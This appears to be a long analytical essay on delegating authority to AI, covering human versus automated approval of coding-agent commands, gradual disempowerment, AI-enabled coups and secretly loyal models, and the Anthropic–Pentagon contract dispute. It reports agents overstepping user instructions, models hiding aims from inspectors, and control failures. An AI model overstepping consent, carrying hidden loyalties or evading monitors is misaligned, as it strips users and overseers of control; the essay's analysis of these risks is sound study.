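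Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. An automated check, in which a separate AI model judges each risky action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people refused six that the check would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

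Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who click quickly. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, and an engineer connected to a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. These problems probably don't account for the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but they could easily make the human figure too low for people doing work they care about.

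Many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point either turned off all permission checks or told the agent to stop asking before running shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Users were much more demanding about the agent's plans and rejected 39% of them. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger. Still, a plan arrives once, before the work starts, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. When the same person has to approve fifty separate commands, each one gives them far less to think about, and they have many more chances to stop paying attention.

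An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of the cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, or about nine of only 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

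It also changes who decides, because the developer writes the default rules about which actions are too risky and customers can adjust them. A programmer who would have refused 14% of dangerous commands gains a good deal of safety and gives up little real authority, because they were exercising so little before.

### The moral crumple zone

The person who clicked "approve" may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the responsibility for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who took much of the blame for the 1979 accident. A loan officer with four minutes per file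 and a programmer who approves a disastrous command as the fifty-first request of the afternoon are in the same position.

The two benefits scandals fit the idea only in part, because judges and inquiries put most of the blame on ministers, senior officials and courts, not on junior staff. But for years before that, the claimants bore the blame. Objectors to the first Robodebt settlement told the court of their shame and hurt at being branded "welfare cheats", when the evidence against them was an averaged income figure and their failure to disprove it.

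Aghion and Tirole mention that some legal specialists had come to think liability should take account of real authority, so that a director with few activities to oversee would answer for more of what went wrong in them. On that principle, which is the opposite of the crumple zone, an officer with 26 files a day should be held more responsible for a bad refusal than one with 105. The risk is that people would welcome overload as an excuse, though less so if responsibility passes to whoever set the number at 105.

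### Checking fewer decisions properly

An officer who receives 105 files a day but has time to check only 21 properly could choose those 21 at random. Suppose 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong. She will find about one mistake a day and miss about four. After 20 working days she will have checked 420 files and found about 21 mistakes, enough to estimate that the error rate is between 3% and 7%. If she skims every file instead, she may catch no more mistakes, and she will have no idea how many she missed.

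A reviewer who checks only a sample gives up control over individual cases but learns about the system that produces them. Sampling works best when many errors share a cause. If half of all Robodebt notices had been wrong, checking 20 random files against payslips would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of finding no errors. Sampling is a poor defence against rare disasters. If a single command deletes a company's database, a reviewer who samples 20% of commands has an 80% chance of missing it, and finding it afterwards may not help.

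Somebody also has to act on what the sample shows. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt were in effect a non-random sample of its decisions, and the department corrected each case without changing the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing tribunal decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, letting independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions, and giving a public body the power to audit the systems that make them. These measures would let outsiders challenge the rule itself, whereas a law requiring a human to approve each debt would not if that person had to apply the same rule.

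Automated checks suit decisions that are too numerous for people to examine and have recognisably wrong answers. Anthropic's check sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. The analysts in the farming trial did read the agent's explanations, and most ended up repeating its arguments. But no automated check would have found a mistake in their choices of method, because all of them were defensible.

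People can then focus on the exceptions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests matching the amount of oversight to the task, with stricter control when an action is irreversible and closer supervision when its result is hard to verify. Drafting an email needs less oversight than sending one. Aghion and Tirole describe a related arrangement in which the agent acts without approval, and the principal reviews the work afterwards and reverses it only if letting it stand would be worse than undoing it. This saves her time on small matters, but it depends on being able to undo the work without too much loss.

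Having a person approve every case is still better when cases are few, mistakes are permanent and the reviewer has time to examine each one. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the automated check handle all the code he writes but goes back to approving the agent's work himself when it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

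Whatever picks the exceptions also decides what the reviewer examines. At the Dutch tax office, for example, a model chose the suspicious applications and a person examined them. Reviewers who see only flagged files will find some errors and may conclude that the model works, but they cannot know whether errors are just as common in the unflagged files. To find out, an officer with time for 21 checks could spend 15 on flagged files and six on files drawn at random from the rest. If she finds errors at the same rate in both groups after a few months, the model has been no better than random selection at choosing which files to check.

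## Competition to delegate and the loss of public leverage

If a bank pays officers to check some of its software's decisions, a rival that lets the software decide alone can answer applicants sooner and charge them less. The first bank may then lose customers even if it makes fewer mistakes, and its directors may drop the checks even though they still think them worthwhile.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this pressure could act on companies, governments and culture together, until people had little influence over any of them. This can happen without anyone planning to seize power, as long as each institution keeps choosing whatever works better at the time.

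### What institutions need from people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions work tolerably well for people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people who will believe it and pass it on. Because people could withhold this support, they have leverage even if they never use it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this leverage matters more than the deliberate steering. They also think it is easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a society without it.

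In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP as pay for more than a century. The two figures are connected because most people can buy things only if someone pays them to work. If software did that work more cheaply, the money would go to whoever owned the software. Firms would have less reason to make what the former workers want, and a strike would no longer stop production.

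Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. AI may come to do both, in which case displaced workers would have no other kind of mental work to move to. Most of the argument depends on this prediction about future systems.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Relative disempowerment could easily be mistaken for success. In a simplified model that the paper illustrates, wages rise as automation advances, then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising wages therefore would not show that the disempowerment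 hypothesis is wrong, which makes it harder to test.

### Firms that drop human review

Employers have several reasons besides speed to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a new expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that do not apply to software. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer learn it, which makes replacement more likely.

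A simple calculation shows how competition could spread the practice. Suppose that firms without human review have 10% of a market and grow 5% faster each quarter than firms that keep it. Their sales start at one-ninth of the careful firms' sales, and this ratio rises by a factor of 1.05 each quarter. They reach half the market when the two groups' sales are equal, so

1.05ⁿ = 9, which gives *n* = ln 9 / ln 1.05 ≈ 45 quarters

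or a little over 11 years. After five years they would have only about 23%.

This can happen even if no firm changes its policy. If the careful firms grow by 1% a quarter, they will be 56% larger after 45 quarters, although their share of the market will have fallen from 90% to 50%. In practice, some would copy their rivals, which would speed up the change.

The result depends on the assumed lead of 5% a quarter. With a lead of 1%, the firms without review would need about 55 years to reach half the market, and with 10% they would need less than six. Mistakes could also remove the lead. If one in ten of the firms without review lost half its business to a mistake each quarter, the group would grow slightly more slowly than the firms with review and never catch up. If only one in fifty did, the group would still reach half the market, after about 14 years.

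Mistakes slow a firm down only if the firm bears the losses they cause. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant bears much of the loss. Liability rules can shift that loss to the bank, and so can customers who go elsewhere. If more than half of all customers would buy only from firms with human review, the other firms could never reach half the market. A law requiring every firm to keep review would remove the advantage of dropping it at home, but competitors abroad might still have that advantage. Firms that keep review could also reduce their disadvantage by checking a random sample of decisions instead of all of them.

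Even a market without any human review would not necessarily be authority capture, because the owners might still set each firm's goals and be able to bring the reviewers back. The calculation shows how competition can spread a practice, but not whether anyone can reverse it.

People may lose out to others who use AI before they have to compete with AI working alone. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of humans and AI assistants could outcompete people without AI, even if the humans on those teams had largely stopped using their own judgment. Important work would then increasingly reflect values that unaided people would not have brought to it. In the farming trial, analysts mostly adopted the agent's choices of method, which shows how this could happen. But they were not competing with anyone, so the trial does not show that such teams would win.

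### Taxpayers, soldiers and audiences

Governments need their citizens' money and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's study of how European states formed. Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A state that wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

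Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people, who tend to have less say as a result. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. If it also had automated surveillance and weapons, it would need fewer police and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Elections could go on as before, while politicians asked AI systems what laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant.

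Governments would have legitimate reasons to delegate work to AI. Automated administration could reduce crime and petty corruption and improve public services. Rivalry between countries is another reason, because a state that relies on people for its defence and economic planning may fall behind one that relies on AI.

The argument about culture, which here includes beliefs, customs, art and media, is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always spread, but communities that adopted the most ruinous ones tended to fail, and the ideas usually disappeared with them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea could survive without benefiting the people who hold it.

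Kulveit and colleagues offer as an early example "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, would then slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The pattern did little harm, and it spread mostly through people who found it entertaining. The case shows that a cultural pattern can pass from one AI model to another, but not that it could do so without people sharing it.

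### Why one institution may not rescue another

People might try to use their influence in one area to protect themselves in another. If they lost their wages, for example, they could vote for a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden onto the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them. If citizens depend on the government's payments instead, it has leverage over them when they have little else to rely on.

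The same difficulty arises with culture. A government strong enough to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have great power over what they see. Giving voters more direct control over the government would limit that power, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to whatever was shaping voters' opinions.

Influence can also spread harm from one area to the next. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to sway lawmakers and public attitudes. Companies that build AI have a similar incentive to oppose rules that would reduce their future profits, and if they succeeded, they would have more money to oppose later ones.

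*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture the leading role and argues that the spiral begins there, because people use the values they get from culture to govern both the economy and the state. As evidence that the spiral has already started, the paper points to social media algorithms, which it says have radicalised politics and shifted election results. Its only source for this is a 2014 book chapter, which is thin support for so large a claim. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, trouble can begin in any of the three systems, so culture does not have to come first.

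### Christiano's slow catastrophe

*What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), is one of the best-known earlier accounts of parts of this process. It starts from the fact that machine learning works by trial and error, which suits goals that are easy to measure. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but there is no such test for helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for her.

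Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. Police forces would get better at reducing reported crimes, which is easier than preventing crime because they can discourage complaints. Investors would own more and more on paper, while their advisers learned to make them feel that their money was having an effect. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually that would become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to systems that also pursue measurable goals.

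*What failure looks like* also anticipated the role of competition. Some countries might "really put on the brakes", but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people elsewhere would be getting richer, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. There might never be a moment when everyone could see that humans had lost control. The second half of the piece covers a separate danger, AI systems that seek influence for themselves and might cause a sudden collapse.

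Christiano presented these as the main problems that would remain if researchers failed at "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues go further and say that people could lose control even if every system did as it was told. In that case, better-behaved AI would not be enough to solve the problem. Their thesis is also harder to defend, because they have to explain why people with capable and obedient assistants would let themselves lose control.

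### Could obedient AI protect people?

Such assistants could warn people early. They could read every proposed law, work out whose influence it would reduce, and argue for citizens who lack the time. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition.

A warning does not change anyone's incentives, though. Suppose the careful bank's AI tells the directors that the whole industry would be better off keeping human review. The directors may agree, but they will still lose customers if they keep it and their rivals don't. An AI acting in the bank's interest might even advise them to drop it. To keep human review, the banks would need an agreement that each could trust the others to honor.

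AI might also help people cooperate, by drafting agreements, finding terms that suit everyone and checking that the parties comply. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will make cooperation easier as fast as it intensifies competition. Kulveit and colleagues list tools for forecasting and collective bargaining among their remedies, so they don't rule this out, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. But people who each had a tireless AI negotiator would be better placed to make such a plan than people are now, and the thesis doesn't yet include a strong enough reason to expect them to fail.

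### Votes, property and earlier automation

Citizens would also keep their votes, their property and the power to make laws, even if nobody needed their work. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies, though most no longer work and few could serve in an army. That is hard to explain if influence depends only on being needed. A defender of that view could answer that pensioners benefit from rules that working people still have the leverage to uphold. This answer leaves open how long the rules would last if nobody had that leverage.

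Oil states provide only limited evidence about what happens when a government no longer depends on taxpayers. Many were undemocratic before they had oil money, so the money may have preserved their form of government rather than caused it. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the change, although Norway still taxes its people and needs them to work.

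Property is a similarly limited safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting from a strong position. Owners can stay wealthy while their share of the economy shrinks. People who own nothing would not have even that protection.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, defends keeping AI agents under human ownership by having them act through companies it calls A-corps. It answers the objection that this would speed up disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation will go to somebody in any case, and that an A-corp's owner has no natural wish to let an AI spend the company's assets on the AI's own aims. That is a fair point about the owner's incentive, but the owner also has to notice what the AI is doing. An owner who understands the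 business poorly would have formal authority over the company but little real authority. The paper says that some other kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies.

The sceptics' best evidence is historical. Mechanisation removed most farm and weaving jobs in the industrial countries, yet ordinary people there gained political influence over the same period. Labour's steady share of American income also suggests that new work has so far replaced the old. Machines that can do nearly all kinds of work could still lead to a different result, but this record puts the burden of proof on those who predict one.

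### Resistance and feedback

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the hypothesis on sociological grounds, objecting that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes the danger worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

People may also react to what they expect before it happens. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may fail even if it was sound. Similarly, people who fear losing their livelihoods could change the law or protest in the streets well before AI could replace them. Jedlička calls this kind of rupture a "social singularity" and suggests that some of the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions, as well as from advanced AI itself.

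Some made-up numbers show how much depends on the direction of the feedback. Suppose that automation costs people 10 points of economic influence on some scale. Each point they lose there costs them *a* points of political influence, and each political point they lose costs them another *b* points of economic influence. If the loop keeps running and *ab* is below 1, their total economic loss is

10 / (1 − *ab*)

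If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the loss grows from 10 points and levels off at about 13. If both are 0.9, it reaches about 53. If *ab* is 1 or more, the loss grows until people have nothing left to lose. If economic losses instead provoke a backlash, so that each point lost raises people's political influence by half a point, then *a* is −0.5. With *b* still at 0.5, the loss shrinks to 8 points.

So the three systems can reinforce one another without leading to total loss. Nobody has measured numbers like these, and they would probably change as people lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why *a* and *b* might be positive, but Jedlička gives reasons why one of them might be negative.

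Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, boycotts and the slow growth of resistance to harmful technologies, and they believe that people can still intervene. But they do not explain when resistance would succeed. Jedlička describes his own historical analogies as mainly heuristic, and they show that people can redirect a technology but not how often this happens.

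The path from one institution's choice to a lasting loss for everybody also has several steps that could fail. After a bank drops human review, its software would have to make decisions that people would not have wanted, many other institutions would have to do the same, and the combined effect would have to weaken the public's ability to change the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how gradual delegation could lead to disempowerment, but says that dependence need not have that result. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it.

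### How far businesses have gone

Surveys show that AI adoption is at an early stage. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 37% of the companies it surveyed saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share no higher than before.

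These figures do not fit the claim that companies already have to delegate to survive. The firms in the market-share example were growing 5% faster each quarter, or about 22% a year, and a lead that large would be easy to see in their accounts. Most of McKinsey's companies reported no effect. Competition can still matter before profits change, because rivals who all adopt the same tool may pass the savings on to customers. A company that adopts AI to keep up might then report no gain, even though it would have lost money without AI.

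Adopting AI also differs from delegating authority to it. A business where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts as using AI, and so does a lender whose software decides every application, so the survey figures don't measure how much authority has moved to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex laws have become and how well democratic methods still influence results. A rise in AI's share of decisions would support the early steps of their argument. The later steps would also need evidence that this rise had made institutions less responsive to the public.

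### What 272 experts expected

Forecasts of what comes next depend on judgment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

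One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covered people handing key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control, and it mentioned that people might feel disempowered or lose mental abilities. The category therefore included both a student who can no longer write an essay and a public that can no longer influence its government. Experts rated the severity only of risks in their own fields, and 127 of them said this risk was in theirs.

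Loss of agency was not among the five risks the experts rated most severe, nor among the five they chose most often when asked to pick the three that worried them most from the whole list. On average, they gave it between a 5% and a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming that governments and companies took sensible and affordable precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

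The ranking is more informative than the percentages. The experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups than for others. This suggests that they were reluctant to give very low probabilities, or that financial losses could easily meet the threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for the survey may worry about AI more than other experts do, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

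Other features of the study may have pushed loss of agency down the list. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that gradual changes are harder to picture on a scale of deaths and dollars than a cyberattack is. Five years is also a short time for a process that might take decades. One expert expected the risk to be "highly neglected" over that period, even though those years might contain all the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes.

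Experts were more worried about two related risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from "competitive dynamics" at 16.6% without extra precautions and 7% with them, and from "power centralization" at 18% and 11%. But "competitive dynamics" referred to AI developers and states racing to release unsafe systems, so its rating is weak evidence of whether ordinary companies will compete by dropping human review.

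The study does point to some of the same causes as Kulveit and colleagues. Its website summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the replacement of human labour among the structural problems that guardrails on AI models may not solve. The full study cites *Gradual Disempowerment* for this point, so it is not independent support. The experts did not rate that argument.

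## Control by the few who build or run the systems

People can lose influence over institutions without anyone planning it, but a small group could also use AI to seize power deliberately. Seizing power has so far required help from many people. A general needs soldiers to surround the parliament, and a president who gives unlawful orders needs officials to carry them out. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn someone.

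If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the probability that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it needs only five, the probability is about 77%. The exact figures mean little, because real plotters choose their helpers carefully and people refuse more readily when they expect others to refuse. But a plot that needs fewer people is much more likely to stay secret.

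*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could reduce the number of people needed for a coup to almost none. It considers future systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can replace soldiers. It estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of such a system by 2030 if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain. A leader with this workforce could ignore strikes and later replace even the people who had backed the coup.

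Copies of one model tend to behave alike. A company that replaces 100 engineers with copies of a single model therefore loses most of the separate chances that someone will refuse an order. This similarity could also benefit the public, since a model that reliably refuses to help with a coup would refuse wherever it runs. Much depends on whose orders the model follows and who can change that.

### Loyalty to an institution's leaders

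An AI workforce is "singularly loyal", in Forethought's phrase, if it obeys one person or a small group above all else. Leaders can want such a workforce for ordinary reasons, such as getting things done faster, before any of them thinks of a coup. Forethought imagines an AI company that builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers say that would hurt productivity. The system would then obey an instruction that breaks no law but makes a later coup easier.

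In another scenario, an army facing a rival power buys robots in a hurry. Their developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which they should obey if the two conflict.

A rule for when military AI should refuse orders would be hard to write even without time pressure. Heads of state have legitimate authority over armies, and officers have good reason not to want machines that choose which orders to obey. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may not know enough to tell who is right. A system that refuses whenever it is in doubt will be of little use to an army, but one that always gives the head of state the benefit of the doubt will obey a head of state who attempts a coup with a plausible legal argument.

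Human soldiers have never solved this problem either. But some of them would refuse a plotter's orders, and the plotter cannot find out how many without revealing the plot. With AI, a plotter who had private access to one copy of the model could test different orders and justifications until one worked, then give the same order to the whole army.

### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually advances someone else's interests. This would be a very complete form of authority capture, because the people with formal authority would not know they had lost any control.

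A government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might try to create a secretly loyal AI system, but Forethought considers the executives of a leading AI company the most likely source. At present, even they would find it very difficult. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their aims, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. Making a prominent system secretly loyal would also take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice.

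If AI takes over the development of AI, those colleagues will no longer be there. A secretly loyal system could also pass its loyalty to successors it helped build. An army that inspects a system only when buying it might therefore be several generations too late. The company that built the system might also have better tools for hiding a loyalty than the army has for finding one.

This argument depends on how good detection tools become, which nobody knows yet. Forethought expects them to improve a great deal and does not claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding it. Even with good tools, an inspector might fail if the developer withholds the training data or access to the model's internals.

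### Exclusive access to powerful models

A small group might not need AI inside the army if it alone had AI that could break into the army's systems or design better weapons. Forethought expects fewer companies to compete at the frontier as costs rise, and cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. It also expects fewer people within each company to have full access. Companies have good safety reasons to restrict dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive could demand an exemption. AI could also replace many of the researchers who now need access.

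Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. The advantage this gives them grows with the speed of progress. If the best models double on some measure of ability every year, a company with a six-month lead has a model about 1.4 times as capable as the public's. If they double every two months, the same lead makes its model eight times as capable.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to make the gap between internal and public models permanent. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff have found these internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want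 training to stop. One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it also gives the company's leaders an ability that nobody outside can match. The case for an internal-only policy is therefore strongest when the company makes little use of the model itself. If the company keeps using the model to do research, advise executives and build the next model, most of the risk of exclusive access remains, and outsiders are less likely to discover what the model can do. Stopping training would avoid both dangers, but a company that stopped alone might leave a less careful rival in the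 lead.

### When helping one person weakens another

An AI system can shift power towards the person it serves even if that person does not intend to take power from anyone. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. In their example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet.

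One measure of a person's empowerment is the mutual information between her actions and what happens later, which is roughly how much someone could tell about the outcome from knowing what she did. Suppose a meeting room has four free slots, and a team member is equally likely to ask for any of them. If she always gets the slot she asks for, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the manager's assistant has reserved three of them, she gets the fourth whatever she asks for, and her empowerment is zero. She still gets a room, so a survey of only whether staff could hold their meetings would not detect the loss.

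Bystander disempowerment is the difference

*D* = *J*(reference assistant) − *J*(actual assistant)

where *J* is the bystander's empowerment added up over time, with later moments counting for less. The reference assistant might be one that acts at random. If *D* is positive, the actual assistant has reduced the bystander's influence.

Yang and colleagues prove that if the assistant takes enough actions that help its user but harm a bystander, the bystander ends up worse off unless its other actions make up for the loss. If it takes such actions 20 more times than the reference assistant would, and each reduces her total by at least 0.1 bits, she loses at least 2 bits. The proof is little more than addition, so the interesting question is how often assistants behave this way.

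Yang and colleagues trained assistants in simulated grids, where a user and a bystander moved towards their own goals and the assistant could shift boxes that blocked the way. The assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment and took no account of the bystander's. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions.

These percentages do not apply to offices, because the grids are far simpler and the simulated bystander never complains or changes tactics. More usefully, the same grids produced very different rates when the assistants had different objectives. More capable assistants also did not always do more harm, so a developer may be able to make a system more helpful to its user without making it worse for everyone else.

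An assistant could be designed to maximise the user's empowerment plus *λ* times the bystander's, where *λ* is the weight given to the bystander. Yang and colleagues mention such an objective but do not study it. The developer would presumably choose *λ*, and a user who paid for the assistant would usually prefer a low one. A low *λ* matters little when only meeting rooms are at stake. But if the user is a president and the bystanders are judges and opposition parties, an assistant that keeps widening the president's options could weaken the courts and the opposition even if nobody asked it to.

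### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the American military had a dispute over whether an AI supplier may limit what a government does with its product. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects a target and launches the strike itself. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history.

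In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

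Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called these concerns understandable at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

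Hegseth had a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and the two uses were lawful ones that Congress could have banned. The department also said Anthropic had wanted a say in live operations. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An official who must call a supplier before acting has given the supplier real authority over that decision, even if the supplier has good reasons for its answer.

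Anthropic's limits could also check the state, as soldiers and officials do when they refuse an order. A government that replaces those people with AI loses that check unless someone builds refusal into the software or the contract. The maker of a system may also know better than its customers where it fails. A limit that both sides agree on before the system is in use gives the supplier much less power than a telephone call would, because the department can plan around it or buy something else.

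The department had another supplier available, as OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal therefore could not prevent a lawful use of AI that the government was determined to pursue. This weakens both the claim that Anthropic held a veto and the hope that suppliers will restrain the state. If each supplier has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous request, and five suppliers decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is only 59%.

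Changing suppliers still took time. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and during that time it could be using a system from a company it had called a threat to national security.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that a California court temporarily blocked one designation early on, while a federal appeals court in Washington let the other stand. The final rulings matched these early ones.

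The law at issue in California covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that it could do neither. A deployed model does not change, Anthropic cannot see what the department asks it, and the department tests each new version before relying on it. Officials' behaviour also did not fit their stated fears. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and said that they were "very close".

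The other law refers to "any person" who may manipulate how a product works. On 25 September 2026, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, two of the three judges upheld the designation under that law. They pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They added that a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. They also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

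The majority looked at what Anthropic did and thought its motives didn't matter. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It has an interest in the outcome, but it highlights her most important objection, which is that the majority's reading makes any contractor a security risk if it can enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable, even if it stated the restriction openly.

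The courts disagreed about the government's motives, but their accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic could not intervene in a running system. But by training the system, Anthropic had already influenced what it would refuse, so a company can have authority over a decision it never hears about.

That authority was limited here because the two disputed restrictions were in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Some of the refusals the government complained about in court occurred at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. A department that tests a model and dislikes its refusals can also choose not to buy it, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*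 (2026). Lin agreed that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked. The evidence supports her view that the government went well beyond that, though the appeals court was interpreting a broader law.

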